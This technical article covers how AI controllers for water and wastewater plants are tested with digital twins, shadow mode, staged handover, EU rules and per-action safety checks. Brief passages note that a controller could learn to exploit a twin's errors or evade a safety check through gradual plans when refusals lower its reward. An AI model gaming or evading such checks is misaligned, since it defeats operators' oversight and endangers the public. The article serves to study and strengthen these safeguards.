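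Replay can't show how the plant would have responded to different commands. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (Donâncio, Vercouter and Roclawski, 2022) describes a useful example, a water system in which four fixed-speed pumps fill two elevated tanks. The paper treats them as a single tank of 16,000 m³ with a maximum level of 10 metres. Its floor area is therefore 1,600 m². Operators keep at least 3 metres of water in it for emergencies.

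Suppose that the recorded level in a tank with a surface area of 1,600 m² never drops below 6 metres, and that a new controller would stop a pump delivering 720 m³ an hour two hours earlier than in the records. On the real system, each early stop would lower the level by 2 × 720 / 1,600 = 0.9 metres compared with the records. If the controller did this every night, the level would fall below the 3-metre minimum on the fourth day. In a replay, however, the recorded level is back to normal every morning, so the new controller appears to save two hours of electricity a day at no risk. A good controller would respond to the falling level by pumping for longer, but a replay can't test this because the controller receives only the recorded levels.

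Some companies outside the water sector learn more from their records by varying decisions at random. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), production systems log the probability of each action and correct for it when they learn from the data. For example, if the old controller chose a certain pump schedule on a random tenth of days, an estimate of that schedule's performance can count each of those days ten times.

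This works much less well for long sequences of decisions. If the old controller had a 90% chance of making the new version's choice each hour, their choices would match for all 24 hours on only 8% of days (0.9²⁴). Most water controllers also don't choose at random, so their records may contain no examples of the new version's choices.

### Running both versions in the twin

The next step is to let each version control the twin in a closed loop, so that its actions affect the readings it receives later. Donâncio and colleagues built such a simulator using three years of one-minute records. It takes water demand from the records because a simulated pump can't generate realistic demand. It calculates the flows, electricity use and tank levels from the controller's own actions. Each simulated day starts with the tank level from the end of the previous day, so a controller can't save money by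 leaving the tank empty at midnight.

For a fair comparison, the old and new versions need identical demand, weather, sensor noise and faults, so engineers should generate these sequences before the runs. If the simulator instead generates weather during the run, using the same stream of random numbers it draws from at each pump start, a version that starts pumps more often will soon be tested under different weather. The exception is faults that the controller causes, such as a motor overheating from frequent starts, which should count against the version responsible.

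The comparison should begin with safety violations and move on to cost only if the new version is at least as safe. Combining the two into one score can hide a serious problem. If the score charges €5,000 for each violation of the minimum pressure and the new version saves €50 a day on electricity, the savings over 300 days come to €15,000. The new version could then cause three more violations than the old one and still get the same score.

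Engineers should also record how close each run came to a limit. If the minimum tank level is 3 metres, a version that stays above it in every run but often lets the level fall to 3.1 metres leaves less margin for errors in the twin than one that never goes below 4.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the new version completes 300 simulated days without a violation. If the true probability of a violation in a run is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

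(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the controller completes all 300 test runs without a violation, the test rules out a violation rate much above 1% with 95% confidence. For any large number n of clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n. A single violation in the 300 runs would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

A rate of 1% per day would still mean three or four violations a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year, the utility would need about 1,100 days without a violation. Donâncio and colleagues' records cover about that many days, but the calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, and consecutive days in one summer are not. Repeating the same few storms with different sensor noise adds little. If 300 runs use only ten storms, and the noise never changes whether a violation occurs, they count as only ten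 runs and the upper bound is 26%.

The test also has to include scenarios about as often as they occur in reality. Even then, a test of 300 random days has a 22% chance of missing a dangerous combination of events that occurs on 0.5% of days. Searching deliberately for such combinations is a separate task from estimating how often they occur.

The 1% bound also applies only to the twin. Let s be the probability that the twin shows a violation in a situation where the real plant would have one. Then

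p_plant ≤ p_twin / s

If the twin catches only half of the real violations (s = 0.5), the bound doubles from 1% to 2%. If tanks in the twin can't overflow, s is zero for overflows, and no number of runs provides any evidence about them.

Developers can also weaken the test by trying too many versions. A controller with a true violation rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 runs. If a team tries 20 such controllers on separate sets of scenarios, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. Retuning a controller after each failure and retesting it on the same scenarios causes a similar problem, because the developers may fix only the cases they have seen. The final 300 scenarios should be new to everyone who tuned the controller.

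Computing time is usually a smaller obstacle. A simulation of San Diego's planned water recycling system takes about 20 minutes to cover 24 hours of operation, according to IWA's *Winning with Twinning*. At that speed, 300 days would take about 100 hours on one computer.

### Why paired runs need fewer simulations

Electricity costs vary far more between hot and cool days than between two reasonable controllers. If both versions run on the same day, most of that variation cancels out. The variance of the difference in cost is

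σ_d² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two versions' daily costs and ρ is the correlation between them.

Suppose each version's daily cost has a standard deviation of €100, and the new version saves €20 a day on average. If the two versions are simulated on different days, their costs are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and the difference between them has a standard deviation of €141. An 80% chance of detecting the saving at the 5% significance level then requires about 390 days for each version, or 780 simulations. If both versions are simulated on the same days, ρ might be 0.95. The standard deviation of the difference would then fall to €32, and the test would need only about 20 days, or 40 simulations.

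Pairing also helps with violations. Suppose that both versions run through the same 1,000 scenarios with these results:

| | New version safe | New version violates a limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 969 | 1 |
| **Old version violates a limit** | 13 | 17 |

The old version failed 30 times and the new one 18 times. If those totals came from two separate sets of scenarios, a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time between equally safe versions. In the paired test, the evidence about which is safer comes from the 14 scenarios where only one version failed, not the 17 where both did. If the versions were equally safe, each of those 14 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about once in 550 tests.

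Pairing also identifies the one scenario where the update made things worse. Engineers should study that run before accepting the new version, because the totals alone, 18 against 30, don't show it. The cause could be trivial, or it could be a new weakness that matters in a situation the other 999 scenarios barely cover.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the new version receives live data and calculates commands, but the old one keeps control of the plant. This tests the connection to SCADA as well as the controller. It can reveal problems that a twin supplying clean data on time would not, such as readings that arrive late, under the wrong name or in the wrong unit, or software that responds too slowly when the computer is busy.

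Shadow mode has the same basic limitation as replay. The old controller is still running the plant, so the new one is never tested on conditions that its own decisions produced.

The recorded commands can also be misleading if the controller has a memory. For example, the new version might have a chlorine target 0.1 mg/l higher than the old one's and raise its dose every ten minutes by 60% of the remaining error. If it controlled the plant, it would reach its target and stop raising the dose. In shadow mode its commands have no effect, so the error stays at 0.1 mg/l and the commanded dose keeps climbing, by 8.6 mg/l in a day. Engineers might then reject a good controller or, worse, switch it on with this dose still in its memory. The usual remedy is to reset the controller's memory at every step to the dose the plant actually received, and to start from that dose at the handover.

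A twin can make shadow mode more informative. Every hour, engineers can start two simulations from the plant's current state, one under each controller, and compare the results. The comparison estimates what the new commands would have done under current conditions, although this estimate depends on the same twin as the earlier tests.

### Handing over in stages

When the new version first controls real equipment, it can start with one pumping station or one of several parallel treatment lines, during staffed hours and within narrow limits. A utility might at first let an aeration controller choose oxygen setpoints only between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/l, well away from the levels at which ammonia treatment fails. PLCs should enforce these limits, because a faulty controller may also fail to apply limits in its own code.

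*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes similar caution among companies that use reinforcement learning in production. They usually confine it to a small part of a larger system. Meta's advertising system, for instance, uses it to tune the parameters of an existing bidding controller.

*BALLAST* (2026) proposes exact limits and durations for introducing a security tool at a new water facility. The tool is not a process controller, but it keeps changing the plant's control configuration to make attacks harder. It spends 14 days in shadow mode and may move on only after its twin's error has stayed below 0.1 for seven consecutive days. For the next 14 days, it makes changes half as often and keeps twice the usual distance from the edge of the safe range. If the safe range for a tank were 3 to 9 metres, for example, the tool would stay between 4.2 and 7.8 metres instead of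 the usual 3.6 and 8.4. Any violation returns the plant to a fixed configuration and alerts the operators.

To pass this second stage, the tool must complete 5,000 changes without a violation. At one change every four minutes, the fastest rate this stage allows, it can make 5,040 in 14 days. Even if all the changes were independent, 5,000 without a violation would only put the upper bound on the violation rate at 0.06% per change. In normal use the tool can make up to 720 changes a day, so that rate would still allow a violation every two or three days. The stage is useful for finding frequent failures, but two weeks of success is weak evidence of long-term safety, particularly if the weather was mild.

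Live trials can also compare versions by switching between them, for example on alternate days. These switchback experiments need care in water systems because one version can leave the plant in a worse state for the other. If version A ends its day with an empty tank, the cost of refilling it counts against version B. At a wastewater plant where sludge stays in the tanks for nine days, daily switching would mix the two versions' effects on the bacteria almost completely. Running the versions on two parallel treatment lines would be better, provided the lines performed alike beforehand.

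Staff should also test switching back to the old version during a quiet shift, timing how long it takes and checking that the old version starts with the current tank levels and doses. The trigger for switching back has to leave enough time for this. In Donâncio and colleagues' tank, a shortfall of 720 m³ an hour lowers the level by 0.45 metres an hour. If the trigger is at 3.5 metres, staff have 67 minutes to reverse the fall before the tank reaches its minimum. Switching back doesn't restore the plant itself, so if the new version has starved the bacteria that remove ammonia, they may take weeks to recover under any controller.

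After testing on the twin, a controller can be tested on a small physical copy of the system before it runs the plant. *LC-Opt* (2025) sets out a plan, not yet carried out, to move data-centre cooling controllers from a twin to a small test rig, then to shadow mode, and then to supervised control of non-critical equipment.

### AI controllers on physical water systems

Few published trials have moved an AI controller from a digital twin to real water equipment. The examples below all introduce a controller for the first time, which is easier to report than a routine update but tests less of the procedure above.

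The example closest to ordinary operation comes from Kyung Hee University in South Korea. In *Real-scale demonstration of digital twins-based aeration control policy optimization* (2025), Heo, Oh and colleagues controlled the air supply at a working plant that treats nitrogen-rich wastewater. One group of bacteria turns part of the ammonia into nitrite, and a second group turns the nitrite and remaining ammonia into nitrogen gas. This needs less air than ordinary treatment, but the air supply has to be carefully balanced because too little air produces too little nitrite and too much leaves too little ammonia. The controller aimed for 1.1 parts of nitrite to 1 part of ammonia.

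The group built a mathematical twin from online measurements and reports that it was more than 95% accurate. They then used a method related to reinforcement learning to develop an aeration policy in the twin, repeatedly estimating the policy's long-term results and improving it. At the plant, the controller held the ratio at its target and used 16.7% less electricity while treating about 400 m³ a day. Heo and colleagues put the saving at $19,724 a year, or about 14 cents per cubic metre.

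This is good evidence that a controller developed on a twin can run a real biological process. But the plant is small (Hwaseong can treat 650 times as much water each day), and the electricity saving depends on the baseline and on how similar the wastewater was in the two periods. Holding a ratio steady is also easier to demonstrate than safe behaviour in rare conditions.

The Orange County Water District in California hosts a pilot plant, a miniature of its full-scale water recycling works. The University of California, Irvine built the pilot, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) developed the digital twin. NAWI's *Process Twins for Decision-Support and Dynamic Energy/Cost Prediction in Water Reuse Processes* describes an experiment in which the pilot ran continuously for seven days while software changed the target flow through the membranes every hour, following a plan. Ordinary records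 rarely include settings chosen independently of an operator's judgment, and this experiment produced about 168 of them. In the data held back for testing, 95.62% of the model's predictions were within 2% of the measurements.

A week is too short to show whether the model stays accurate as membranes foul over months, and the test data came from the same week as the training data. At the time, the team was still testing its cost optimiser on the twin. ORNL's *Digital twin innovation cuts energy costs in water purification* describes the next stage, in which the twin changes the pilot's real settings at least once an hour as electricity prices vary, but it gives no figure for the savings. NAWI calls the project the first full-scale twin in the water sector with two-way communication, but the pilot is not full-scale. *Digital Twin Applications in the Water Sector*, by several of the same researchers,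 says Lushan's twin also has two-way communication.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* (Ledesma, 2022) tested a controller on a laboratory network at Aalborg University in Denmark, with real pumps, pipes and an elevated tank. The controller learned from measurements how to manage pressure, without a model of the network, which could make it affordable for small utilities that can't maintain one. A separate supervisor let it experiment as it learned by predicting the effect of each command and overriding any that would take the network outside fixed safe limits.

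The supervisor still needs a model to make its predictions, so its fidelity matters, but predicting whether a tank will stay between two levels takes much less detail than finding the cheapest way to run a network. Ledesma concludes that the laboratory results show the strengths and limits of the method, and that safe exploration is important for controllers that learn. The laboratory reproduces real monitoring and control systems but imitates the behaviour of full-size networks only qualitatively. Tests there can expose communication faults and unstable control, but they can't show how much electricity a city would save.

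Anglian Water's *Safe Smart Systems*, the largest of the four projects, received £7,524,147 to take the first steps towards autonomous control of water systems in the UK. Its partners include Microsoft, Airbus and several other water companies. The project planned to give its first users better information about the network, help them choose the best way to operate it, and let them carry out some of those choices remotely. The project summary gives an estimated completion date of August 2025 but no test results, so it shows interest in autonomous control but not how well it performs.

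### Tests of conventional control in a twin

Some of the best-known tests on twins involve ordinary control programs, which follow rules that engineers wrote. When ACCIONA and Siemens started up the Al Khobar 1 desalination plant in Saudi Arabia in 2020, the pandemic kept engineers from travelling. According to Novo, in *When the plant learns to run itself*, they ran the start-up from Madrid with a simulation of the whole hydraulic system. Before the plant produced any water, they had used the simulation to test the control programs and start-up sequences and to train operators.

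The plant delivered its first water on schedule and later used less than 4 kWh per cubic metre. These appear to be the companies' own figures, and there was no comparison with a start-up that had no twin. The same goes for some other numbers in Novo's article, such as the $1.5 million in maintenance that IDE Technologies expects its twin at Carlsbad, California, to save over five years.

San Diego used its simulation even earlier, while engineers were still designing the works. Sewage flow rises and falls during the day, but the reverse osmosis membranes that purify the water need a steady flow. Engineers used the simulation to develop a control strategy that keeps the flow steady under a range of conditions. The simulation had no live data because the system was unfinished, so by the strict definition it was a digital model rather than a twin.

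Both projects show that simulation is useful for finding mistakes in control logic before water flows, but they provide little evidence about AI controllers. Engineers can read a written rule and work out which situations might break it, whereas a trained neural network may behave unexpectedly between two situations that it handles well. Novo reports that the reinforcement learning results in desalination all come from simulation. One of them, a 16% cut in operating costs through better timing of membrane cleaning, is impressive but weak evidence of what would happen on a real plant.

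### The EU's rules on AI in water supply

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" AI systems. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't name wastewater treatment, so an aeration controller such as Kyung Hee's may fall outside it.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus on AI), in force since 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely to optimise performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

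A controller that doses chlorine would probably count, since a fault could harm people who drink the water. A pump scheduler that only saves electricity is a harder case, because its developer could argue that independent PLC limits would keep the supply safe if it failed. It is unclear under the new definition whether that is enough. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples of systems that should and shouldn't count as high-risk. Novo notes that regulators had not yet explained what the rules mean for a reinforcement learning agent that directly controls a treatment process.

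For high-risk AI in water supply, the main duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, they apply from 2 August 2028. From these dates, the Act requires testing before a system goes into service, against measures and probabilistic thresholds the provider has set in advance. The 300-run calculation is one way to meet such a threshold. The Act doesn't require the tests to take place in a twin, and it also allows tests in real-world conditions under a formal plan.

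Under the Act, an update requires a new conformity assessment if it is a "substantial modification". This means a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider of a water-supply system normally carries out the new assessment itself. A utility that substantially modifies a supplier's high-risk controller takes on the provider's legal duties.

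A provider can avoid repeated assessments by planning changes in advance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes don't count as substantial when the provider specified them at the original assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A provider might specify monthly retraining on new plant data, with the same inputs and limits and a fixed set of tests that each version must pass. Extending a pump controller to chlorine dosing would be different, because it changes the intended purpose. Many updates will fall between these examples. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

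Controllers in service before December 2027 come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. But AI systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026), which could affect many publicly owned utilities. The rules give other owners a reason to postpone major updates, including ones that would make an old controller safer.

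### Guidance from CISA and its partners

Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It advises operators to begin on infrastructure built for testing. Simple simulations are acceptable at first because they allow faster trials, but later tests should use more realistic equipment, including real hardware connected to the simulation. The AI should move to the live system only after enough testing elsewhere.

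The agencies also recommend validating updated models in simulated environments before deployment. They suggest virtual controllers to speed up testing when physical effects don't need modelling. For most changes to pumping or dosing, the physical effects are the main concern, so a utility that follows this advice will need a hydraulic or biological model as well.

Once the AI is running, operators should log its inputs and outputs, keep a record of a known good state, and set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or people. CISA and its partners advise limiting active control by AI without a person involved, and say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

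Like the AI Act, the guidance doesn't require a digital twin, and it never mentions one by name. A utility could follow it with an ordinary offline model, a few spare PLCs and a cautious live trial. That might be enough for a controller that adjusts one pump within narrow limits. It would be a poor basis for handing over control of a whole network, where the effect of a decision depends on the state of every tank.

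## Checking single actions in the twin before they reach the plant

A controller that passed every test before deployment can still choose a bad action in a situation nobody tested. A utility can reduce this risk by simulating each proposed action in the twin and carrying it out only if the result is acceptable. The proposal can come from a controller, an operator or a language model, since the twin needs only the proposed settings.

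### The check and its fallback

The software starts from the twin's current estimate of the plant's state, applies the proposed settings, and simulates the next few hours with forecasts of demand and weather. A rule then compares the result with the plant's limits, such as a minimum pressure of 20 metres in every district. If the action passes, its settings go to the PLCs. If it fails, the fallback is usually to keep the present settings, return to an older controller or call an operator.

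The simulation has to run long enough for the action's effects to appear. Water can take hours to pass through a settling basin, so almost any coagulant dose would look safe in a 30-minute simulation.

The fallback also needs checking, because doing nothing isn't always safe. Suppose the 1,600 m² tank from the previous section is at 4 metres, its minimum is 3 metres, and customers are drawing 720 m³ an hour more than the pumps supply. A controller proposes starting another pump, but the check rejects this because the pressure nearby would be too high. If the fallback is to change nothing, the tank will reach its minimum in 2 hours and 13 minutes. The software should therefore simulate the fallback too, and alert an operator if neither option is safe.

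Checking actions separately can miss their combined effect. If a district has 26 metres of pressure, stopping a pump might lower it to 22 metres, and partly closing a valve might do the same. Each action passes the check on its own, but together they could lower the pressure to about 18 metres. Each simulation therefore has to include actions that the software has already approved.

The check is also weaker if engineers trained the controller in the same twin, because the controller may have learned to exploit that twin's errors. A separately built model is more likely to expose them.

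The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology used this kind of check in its December 2025 demonstration, where a virtual plant tests the AI models' hourly coagulant doses. During a 12-week trial, the plant used 6.88% less chemical than with previous methods and kept turbidity at or below 1 nephelometric turbidity unit (NTU), according to The Asia Business Daily. At one dose an hour, the trial covered about 2,000 doses on real water.

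The newspaper's report doesn't give the rule for accepting a dose or say how many doses the virtual plant rejected. If it rejected none, the check didn't affect the real plant's performance, and the saving came entirely from the AI models.

Even a count of refusals would not show whether they were correct, because a refused dose never reaches the water. Researchers can check them by carrying out the refused actions in a second simulation that stands in for the plant.

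### Simulating the same plan in pieces

*Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) presents a check for aeration and dosing plans. Its main tests concern nitrous oxide, which has about 265 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Bacteria in treatment tanks can produce more of it when they are short of oxygen.

Their simulator, CCSS-IX, is a successor to CCSS-RS, the learned simulator of the Avedøre plant. It divides each predicted change in the plant's state into separate contributions:

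Δz = A·z + B·u + E·w + other terms

Here z is the current state, expressed in the model's internal variables, u is the settings, and w is the outside disturbances, such as inflow and temperature. If the model predicts a rise in nitrous oxide, an engineer can see how much of it comes from the planned settings. Over ten training runs, this model's average error was about 1% higher than that of CCSS-RS, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

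The software first measures how far a plan is from past operation:

score = 0.35·c + 0.65·a

The software finds the ten periods in a set of 64 whose conditions were most like the present ones. It calculates c, the average distance between present conditions and those in the ten periods, and a, the average distance between the proposed settings and the settings used in those periods. For example, a plan with unusual settings (a = 2) under ordinary conditions (c = 0.4) has a score of 1.44. The software treats a plan as unfamiliar if its score is above the 90th percentile of the scores for the calibration periods.

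It then simulates the plan once without interruption and finds the three moments when the settings or disturbances change most, relative to their usual variation. It repeats the simulation with one, two and three cuts at these moments, restarting the model at each cut from the state it had just predicted. An exact model would give the same answer every time, but a learned model may not, even though CCSS-RS was designed to reduce such disagreements. If the uninterrupted run stays within the limit and a run with cuts exceeds it, the prediction of safety is unreliable.

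The check has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The plan is familiar and the runs agree that it is safe | The plan can go ahead |
| Abstain | The plan is unfamiliar and fails the extra test for reopening | The software declines to approve it |
| Reopen | The plan is unfamiliar, but the runs agree about as closely as they do for ordinary plans | The software reconsiders the plan and can approve it |
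| Witness | The plan is familiar and the uninterrupted run looks safe, but a segmented run exceeds the limit | The software refuses the plan and shows the operator which event caused the disagreement |

Anyone who implements the check from the paper will need to correct two details. The formulas use the same 90th percentile to label a plan unfamiliar and to decide whether to reopen it, so no plan could qualify for reopening. The software must use a looser limit, since it reopened plans in the tests. The published algorithm would also accept a familiar plan if every run exceeded the limit, because the runs would then agree. Presumably the software removes such plans at another stage.

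Simethy and colleagues work through one low-oxygen plan that lasts 16 time steps. The limit for nitrous oxide is 0.0465, and the uninterrupted run peaks at 0.0426, about 8% below it. The largest change in the plan is a jump in aeration at step 6. When the software interrupts the simulation there, the peak rises to 0.0549, which is 18% above the limit. The software therefore rejects the plan and attributes the difference between the two runs to the aeration change. The rejection was correct, because the peak in BSM2, the benchmark simulation that stands in for the plant, is 0.0599, also above the limit.

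A simple safety margin would also have caught this case. A rule requiring predictions to be at least 10% below the limit would have rejected any above 0.0419. The paper compares several ways of cutting the simulation but doesn't compare them with such a margin, which would need less computation and be easier to explain.

### Results at 16 and 24 steps

BSM2 classed 17 of 27 low-oxygen plans as unsafe. The uninterrupted CCSS-IX run predicted that 15 of those 17 were safe. Even if it also correctly predicted that all ten safe plans were safe, 15 of its 25 safe predictions (60%) would have been wrong.

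A larger test at 16 steps, with 16 versions of the trained model, produced 840 initial approvals, of which 187 were false-safe. The results depended heavily on where the software cut the simulation:

| Position of the cuts | False-safe approvals caught, out of 187 | Safe plans refused, out of 653 |
|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway through | 20 | 9 |
| Random moments | 19 | 6 |
| Largest changes in settings or disturbances | 93 | 16 |
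| Moments chosen to challenge the prediction most | 130 | 20 |

Cutting at the largest changes reduced the share of approved plans that exceeded the limit from 22% to 13%. Searching for the most challenging cuts caught 37 more false-safe approvals and refused only four more safe plans. That search seems to need only the model's own predictions, so a plant with enough computing power might prefer it, but its cuts may not match events an operator would recognise.

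The method failed on longer plans. At 24 steps, cutting at the largest changes caught none of 194 false-safe approvals, and the more thorough search caught 48. A utility that tested the check only on short plans could badly overestimate its value for longer ones.

A gradual plan could also escape the check. If a controller lowers the oxygen setpoint a little at every step, the plan has no large change at which to cut it. Simethy and colleagues warn that an operator could deliberately evade the check this way. A reinforcement learning controller could learn to do the same without intent if refusals lowered its reward during training.

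### Why the biggest savings were unsafe

The safe low-oxygen plans saved a median of 2.41% of aeration energy. Savings among the unsafe plans reached 7.02%, although this number is labelled a median in a figure caption in the paper. A plan saves electricity by supplying less air, which makes the bacteria more likely to run short of oxygen and release nitrous oxide. Software that ranks plans by energy saving will therefore tend to put unsafe ones near the top, and will recommend them if the twin fails to predict the nitrous oxide.

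A familiar plan can also be unsafe, so refusing unfamiliar plans doesn't solve this problem. In a small BSM2 test of 12-step plans, the most familiar plans happened to be the aggressive low-oxygen ones. A policy that used only familiarity chose an unsafe plan in all three scenario groups, while a policy that chose the plan with the best prediction, with no filter, did so in one. The full check chose no unsafe plan, but with only three groups, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 71%. With 16-step plans, it chose an unsafe plan a third of the time.

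Tests on records from two real plants included more cases. Simethy and colleagues scored each policy by adding one point for every needless refusal and a larger penalty for every unsafe approval. They report the totals for three different penalties, from which the number of each error can be calculated:

| Plant and policy | Unsafe approvals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Avedøre, familiarity only | 17 | 0 |
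| Avedøre, full check | 3 | 27 |
| Agtrup, familiarity only | 2 | 2 |
| Agtrup, full check without reopening | 0 | 7 |
| Agtrup, full check with reopening | 0 | 5 |

At Avedøre, the check prevented 14 unsafe approvals but caused 27 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe approval would do. With a penalty of four points per unsafe approval, the combined score for both plants fell from 78 to 44, a 43.6% improvement. Avedøre contributed 29 of those 34 points, although the paper attributes the gain to Agtrup. Reopening made a difference only at Agtrup, where it recovered two safe plans.

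These replays cover only settings that the plants actually used, so they can't show what a new plan would have done. BSM2 can simulate new plans, but it is itself a model, so a plan it classes as safe might release too much nitrous oxide at a real plant, and some of the refusals counted as correct might have been unnecessary. The 93 catches show that the check can find disagreements between CCSS-IX and BSM2. Nobody has yet used it to control a working plant.

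### Setting the limits with conformal risk control

Simethy and colleagues base their limits on conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how strict a check should be. Let R be the share of n past cases in which a given limit would have led to a harmful approval. The method chooses the loosest limit for which

(n·R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable rate of harmful approvals. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. With 64 past cases and α = 0.10, the limit may allow five harmful approvals, since 6/65 is 9.2%, but not six, since 7/65 is 10.8%. On average, the probability of a harmful approval in the next case is then at most 10%, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the past ones.

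CCSS-IX uses the idea less directly, setting its limits at the 90th percentiles of two scores, one for unfamiliarity and one for disagreement between runs. These limits control how often the software flags ordinary plans, but not how often an approved plan exceeds the nitrous oxide limit. The method could therefore work as designed and still produce the false-safe approvals that remained in the 16-step test. To limit such approvals directly, a utility would need calibration cases in which it knew whether each approved plan had turned out safe.

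The condition about past and future cases is also hard to satisfy at a treatment works, because sensors drift, seasons change and operators replace equipment. The 64 periods from last spring may not represent conditions in November.

### Five ways to check a language model's actions

Language models can read alarms, manuals and weather warnings, which ordinary controllers can't use. But they can also propose a plausible action that makes matters worse. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares five ways to validate such proposals in a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone. The simulation has 113 variables, 22 alarms, five pairs of main and standby pumps, and 11 interlocks, which are independent safety functions that override other commands when a measurement becomes dangerous.

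The researchers tested 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking tank. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The language-model agent could change setpoints and production, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but it couldn't bypass the interlocks. It had up to four attempts to get a proposal accepted.

In the first set-up, the software carried out any command that was valid and within range. In the second, another call to the same language model checked whether the proposal was sensible. The third used a digital twin to simulate the next 30 minutes and compare the proposal with doing nothing. The fourth applied fixed rules that checked whether the agent had cited real measurements, identified the hazard, followed the required procedure and stayed within its authority. The fifth combined the fixed rules with a 30-minute simulation.

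The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers also tested it under an earlier procedure that let it intervene every five minutes while a fault lasted.

| Language model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | Fixed rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
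| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The twin helped most when GPT-5 nano could intervene repeatedly. In one scenario, a drum that holds liquid from the top of the distillation column was leaking. Without the twin to check its actions, the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent. With the twin, the system reduced production and the flow out of the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

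In most other cases the twin made little difference, even though it was an exact copy of the simulated plant. A check can only choose among the actions that the agent proposes, and in the four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits.

The fixed rules greatly improved the results of Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. Without validation, it did nothing in four scenarios with one failed pump. With the rules, it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. The rules may have guided the model to the right command by requiring a structured record of evidence and procedures, rather than by blocking bad actions. The experiment can't isolate this effect, because the set-ups also differed in planning and feedback.

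Rules of this kind can let through a properly documented action that has bad physical effects. How well they work also depends on how completely engineers have written them. In a separate test, they blocked 12 of 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a framework for this kind of evaluation and warns that the framework's current version is not a mechanism for approving deployment.

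The language-model judge was the least convincing safeguard. It reduced the number of stops by one in one comparison but increased it by two in two others. The judge was the same model as the agent, so it could easily repeat the error that had produced a bad proposal.

Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance. The four language models are also small and far less capable than the best available in late 2026.

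Real twins would face problems the experiment left out. This twin was given the plant's exact state and active faults, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the check ran. The fastest fault stopped the plant 6.9 minutes after it began. Mistral 7B with the twin averaged 6.75 minutes per decision, so on a running plant it would probably have acted too late. GPT-5 nano took about two minutes, mostly because of the simulations.

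### Language-model agents in water simulators

In 2026, studies of language-model agents for water systems have mainly tested whether the agents improve control. They provide much less evidence about using a twin to screen each action.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, tested an agent that controls seven pumps in the sewers of a city in eastern China. They simulated ten real rainstorms with a calibrated model in SWMM, a standard simulator for urban drainage. The existing rules start a pump when a storage tank reaches a certain level. The agent reads official weather warnings and can start pumping before the rain arrives, which leaves more room in the sewers. It reduced the combined volume of flooding and sewer overflows by 69.1 to 90.6%.

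Model predictive control achieved 78.9 to 95.3%, but it used perfect rainfall forecasts and measurements throughout the network, which no real city has. A simple rule that empties the tanks whenever a warning arrives would have been a more useful comparison, because it might achieve much of the same benefit without a language model.

As a safeguard, the software ignores the agent's advice until an hour before the forecast rain, then adopts it only if rainfall is increasing or water levels are already high. Otherwise the existing control continues. This is a sensible fallback, but the software doesn't simulate each proposed action first. Tian and colleagues also found that replacing words in the instructions with synonyms changed the results, so a utility should test the agent again whenever the prompt is reworded.

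In *WaterAdmin*, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the language model a smaller role. It reads descriptions of local events and predicts water demand, while a separately trained neural network sets the pumps and valves. They divided the work this way partly because a language model might propose physically impossible settings. They tested the system in EPANET on a standard 97-node network.

With demand predictions for six hours, the system used 71% less energy than the same kind of neural network without them. But pressure was below the 20 psi minimum (about 14 metres of head) in 14.95% of cases and above the maximum in 7.57%. A real network couldn't operate with these results. EPANET's built-in rules kept pressure too high most of the time but let it fall below the minimum in only 3.09% of cases. The system's training penalised violations but didn't prevent them, and no later check blocked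 the actions that caused them.

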